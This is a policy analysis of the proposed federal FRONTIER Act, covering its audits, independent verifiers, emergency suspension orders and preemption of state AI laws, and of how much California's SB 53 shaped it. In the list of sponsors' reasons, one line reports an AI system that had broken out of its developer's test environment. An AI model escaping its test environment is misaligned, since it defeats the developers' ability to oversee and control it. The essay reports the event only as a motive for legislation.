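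Developers would also have to give a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, an unredacted copy of each document they publish. That official would see what a company had redacted, which California's officials have no routine way to do.

### Audits and emergency orders

The FRONTIER Act has two kinds of outside check. One is a yearly audit of whether a large developer has followed its own framework. It would apply to developers with revenue above $50 million that have spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. Neither the auditor nor the developer could have a financial interest in the other, and payment could not depend on the result. The developer would publish the report with redactions. The audit mostly supports disclosure, because a company could pass it by following a lax framework. However, the Under Secretary would set minimum requirements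 for frameworks, which would limit how lax they could be.

A very large developer, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have to hire an independent verification organization licensed by the Under Secretary. The verifier would judge whether the company's precautions were adequate, including those for models used only internally. The bill defines adequate precautions as those that make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and two competent verifiers could easily disagree about whether they do.

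The verifier would report at least every six months, and its report would start a short exchange:

1. The verifier sends its findings and recommended corrections to the company and the Under Secretary at the same time.
2. Within 14 days, the company tells the verifier what it has done or intends to do.
3. Within another seven days, the verifier gives its opinion on whether that is enough.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company sends the Under Secretary a summary that includes the verifier's opinion. It must also publish a redacted version of the report.

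The bill would fine a company for skipping a step, but it does not expressly require the company to carry out the recommendations. Bullock had found a similar gap in the June draft. The Under Secretary would have to write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action", but that phrase appears among the rules for licensing verifiers, so it may not apply to developers. For most dangers, then, the main effect of even the bill's strongest audit would be that officials and the public learn that a company ignored advice.

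Under the emergency power, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days and could continue only if the Secretary made a fresh finding. Breaking an order could cost $10 million per violation per day, and a person who did so willfully could go to prison for up to ten years. Congressional committees would get a copy of each order within three days, along with any technical assessment behind it, and would learn much more from these than from the yearly incident summary.

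The FRONTIER Act has two features that could make it hard to strengthen later. The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending but not lower them, so a cheaply trained model with dangerous abilities could fall outside the law until Congress acted. The bill's only funding is fees to cover the registry, although the new office would also need experts to read the filings. The Great American AI Act would have authorized $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, which was receiving about $15 million.

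### How companies and officials changed position

In 2025 Anthropic called disclosure a practical first step. In June 2026 it wrote that "transparency alone is no longer sufficient" and that governments needed a bigger role. It asked for independent evaluation, security requirements and legal authority to block dangerous releases, with fines tied to a company's global revenue. These rules would apply to models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act.

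Anthropic gave the pace of AI progress as its reason. It pointed out that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities that year, including some in every major operating system and browser. It did not argue that reports published under state disclosure laws had revealed a danger or that the laws had failed. Anthropic learned of Mythos Preview's abilities by testing its own model, so it would have had this evidence without any disclosure law. Anthropic also had an interest in shaping a power that the government might use against its products, and its proposal included safeguards against misuse of that power.

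OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53, published a blueprint for a federal framework in the same period. It proposed evaluations for severe risks, comparable transparency reports, third-party audits and a "procurement gate", which would presumably make compliance a condition of selling to the government. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objected that the blueprint lists duties that can only be met in sequence, because the most important ones depend on evaluation methods that do not yet exist. This is a good argument for standardizing tests before relying on audits, but a weaker one for waiting, since companies and regulators are unlikely to develop the methods unless somebody has to use them.

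The Trump administration also changed its approach. According to Bullock, officials had spent months dismissing national security concerns about AI and trying to displace state safety laws. After Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, they began to discuss mandatory licensing before release, and in early June Trump signed an order setting up voluntary reviews of new models. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to stop Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model, which in practice meant Anthropic had to withdraw it from the public.

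That episode may explain the design of the FRONTIER Act's emergency power. Anthropic said in June that the blocking authority it wanted went beyond existing proposals in Congress, and the bill included that authority in July. This provision is the strongest in the bill, but it would also restrain the government, since its procedure would be the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model over imminent catastrophic risk. The procedure would give the developer a hearing and access to the courts, which export controls were not designed to provide.

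### The price of a national standard

The June draft would have displaced state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. Its sponsors said it would "federalize" the laws of California, New York and Illinois, but Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) notes that the draft did not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) also interprets the draft as able to displace all three. Opponents included groups representing industry, civil society and labour, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026).

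Brad Carson, the president of ARI, called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn the states' minimum standards into a federal maximum. Bullock made the most detailed case against the draft, though he praised its safety provisions as the best yet proposed at the federal level. He argued that courts would consider a state law's effects as well as its wording. The Supreme Court once struck down a California ban on selling meat from inhumanely treated pigs because the ban effectively regulated slaughterhouses, which only the federal government could do. By the same reasoning, a state law on chatbots and children might be struck down if companies could obey it only by training their models differently.

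Bullock worried most about the future state laws that the draft would have blocked from 2027 through 2029. States have found it much easier than Congress to pass AI laws, and he expected growing risks to make stronger state laws possible in those years. If the draft blocked them and Congress failed to act, the country could be left with rules written for the models of 2026.

*Frequently Asked Questions* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026) gives the sponsors' reply that the three-year limit would force Congress to stay engaged. State attorneys general would help enforce the federal rules and could request the confidential reports, so the public would not depend on one federal agency. The draft would also have preserved product liability claims and state laws on how businesses use AI.

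The reply about the time limit is somewhat persuasive, since a ceiling that expires gives developers a reason to negotiate. But three years is a long time in AI. In the just over eight months between the signing of SB 53 and the June draft, Anthropic went from supporting a transparency law to asking for power to block releases.

The FRONTIER Act narrowed the range of state laws it would displace and dropped the time limit. States could still protect children, regulate businesses that use AI and enforce general laws. They could not set their own requirements for developers on catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits or incident reports, and only Congress could lift that ban. States also could not require developers to get outside approval before releasing a model. A state security standard for storing model weights seems to fall outside the three banned subjects, though developers would probably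 challenge one in court.

The change won over several critics. In *What They're Saying*, a collection of favourable reactions published by Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, Bullock calls the revised bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced". Americans for Responsible Innovation was less satisfied. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, it objected to the remaining preemption and to the lack of any way for whistleblowers to report violations. The June draft had protected employees who reported breaches of federal law, but the July bill has no whistleblower section.

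AVERI, a research institute on AI auditing, liked the bill but wanted state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements were ready. If Congress passed the bill on March 1, 2027, California might have to stop enforcing SB 53 that day, because the preemption clause has no later starting date. Developers would not have to publish a federal framework or arrange an audit until March 2028, and the licensed verifiers could start later still. SB 53, a disclosure law that companies already follow, would be gone for a year before the stronger federal law replaced it. Congress could fix this by adding a sentence that delays preemption until the federal duties begin.

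### What has become law

Three state laws now cover frontier developers, and only Illinois's requires audits. Congress has passed no comparable law. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by September 17 (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). CBS News reported in *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026) that some House Democrats asked Speaker Johnson to delay a recess until members had passed AI safeguards. LaCasse judged that the chance of passing a safety law before the November election "may be remote", and Congress did not pass one.

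The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with Trump on September 29, is also not law, and its commitments are voluntary. Reuters reported on December 3, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. If the auditors find real problems and publish them, Congress could learn something useful. But Malhotra and colleagues found that voluntary programmes reduce the demand for strict rules most when a whole industry joins, and the signatories include most of the leading American developers.

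After the midterm elections, Democrats are set to control both chambers of Congress from January 2027. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects that the result could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight but will not end the patchwork of state laws. Unpassed bills lapse when the new Congress begins, so sponsors will have to reintroduce the FRONTIER Act. Democratic committee chairs will be able to call hearings and issue subpoenas, which may help them get answers that OpenAI did not give to Casar's letters. Passing a new law will be harder, since most bills need 60 votes in the Senate and Trump can veto them.

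### Did SB 53 lead to the stronger bills?

If disclosures made under SB 53 had motivated the federal bills, the sponsors would have had good reason to mention them. A lawmaker who wants to require audits could hardly ask for a better argument than a company's own alarming report. In the release announcing the FRONTIER Act, the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Trahan, Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, six members explain why they support it:

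- Trahan and Obernolte refer to the growing capability and rapid advance of AI.
- Scott Peters, a California Democrat, says the window for good policy is closing and wants to avoid a "fifty-state patchwork".
- Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, likes the bill's focus on a few large companies.
- Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, calls the situation a "four-alarm fire".
- Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, cites the AI system that had broken out of its developer's test environment, news of which had come out that week.

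None of the six sponsors cites a document that a company published because of SB 53. Press releases are more likely to mention dramatic events than system cards, and a sponsor's staff may have used sources that the sponsor never mentions. Still, all six could have said that they learned something from California's law, and they gave other reasons for their bills.

The timing also makes it less likely that SB 53 was the main cause. Hawley and Blumenthal introduced their bill around the time Newsom signed SB 53, before anyone had filed under it. According to DLA Piper, the Great American AI Act included text from older bipartisan bills. California's first official summaries for legislators are not due until January 2027, so only the documents that companies published themselves could have influenced Congress in 2026.

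There is better evidence that rising capabilities motivate legislators. According to Bullock, Trahan wrote that Mythos Preview's hacking abilities had motivated her to support the June draft, after Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democratic partner. This is the clearest case of a disclosure moving a legislator in 2026. Because the danger had not yet harmed anyone, it suggests that legislators don't always wait for a disaster, although most of the congressional letters and hearings came after one. SB 53 may have required a report on Mythos Preview, because outside organizations received access to the model. But Anthropic had published such reports before the law existed, and it had its own reasons to explain why it was restricting the model.

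The hack of Hugging Face came too late to cause the bill. Obernolte and Trahan had published their draft six weeks before Hugging Face announced the break-in. The printed text of the FRONTIER Act is time-stamped July 22, the day after OpenAI admitted responsibility, which left little time for a redesign. The hack gave Houchin a vivid argument and probably made the bill more urgent. It had more influence in California, since Newsom cited such hacks in his September order.

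SB 53 clearly influenced the wording. Bullock found that the June draft took some of its transparency provisions "almost verbatim" from the law, and Trahan's office named the three state laws it wanted to make national. Some wording also seems to come from Illinois law, since the FRONTIER Act likewise calls for auditors with "demonstrated competence to perform the audit". Borrowing text saved drafting time. It also meant developers could hardly tell Congress that publishing a framework was impossible, because they had already complied with SB 53 for months. The revised bill took seven weeks, which *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* calls fast for Congress on any subject, and the sponsors could spend that time on preemption and audits.

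The state laws supplied a motive as well as words, because they gave Republicans and companies something to displace. Obernolte had supported a moratorium on state AI laws in 2025, before SB 53 passed, and Bullock notes that it would have put essentially nothing in their place. To win Trahan's support a year later, Obernolte had to accept federal transparency rules and audits. Three state laws made a uniform national standard more valuable to companies and made it harder to obtain one without offering something in return. Pahle and colleagues described the same process in climate policy. This influence came from the legal duties themselves and would have been much the same whatever the system cards disclosed.

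Poor disclosure also informed one part of the debate. Bullock argues for letting a federal agency set minimum standards, citing xAI's framework, which complies with SB 53 but describes the company's practices only in cursory and general terms. The draft he was commenting on already included minimum standards, so his example supports the idea but doesn't explain its origin. It does show that a weak report can be evidence for a stronger rule, as long as an expert reads it and tells legislators what is missing.

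SB 53 therefore had considerable influence on the form of the federal bills and some on the bargain behind them, but it contributed little to the sense of urgency. In New York, however, its text helped to replace a stronger rule. Subramanyam described the FRONTIER Act, which includes audits and emergency orders, as "only the first step", the same phrase that supporters had used about SB 53 a year earlier.
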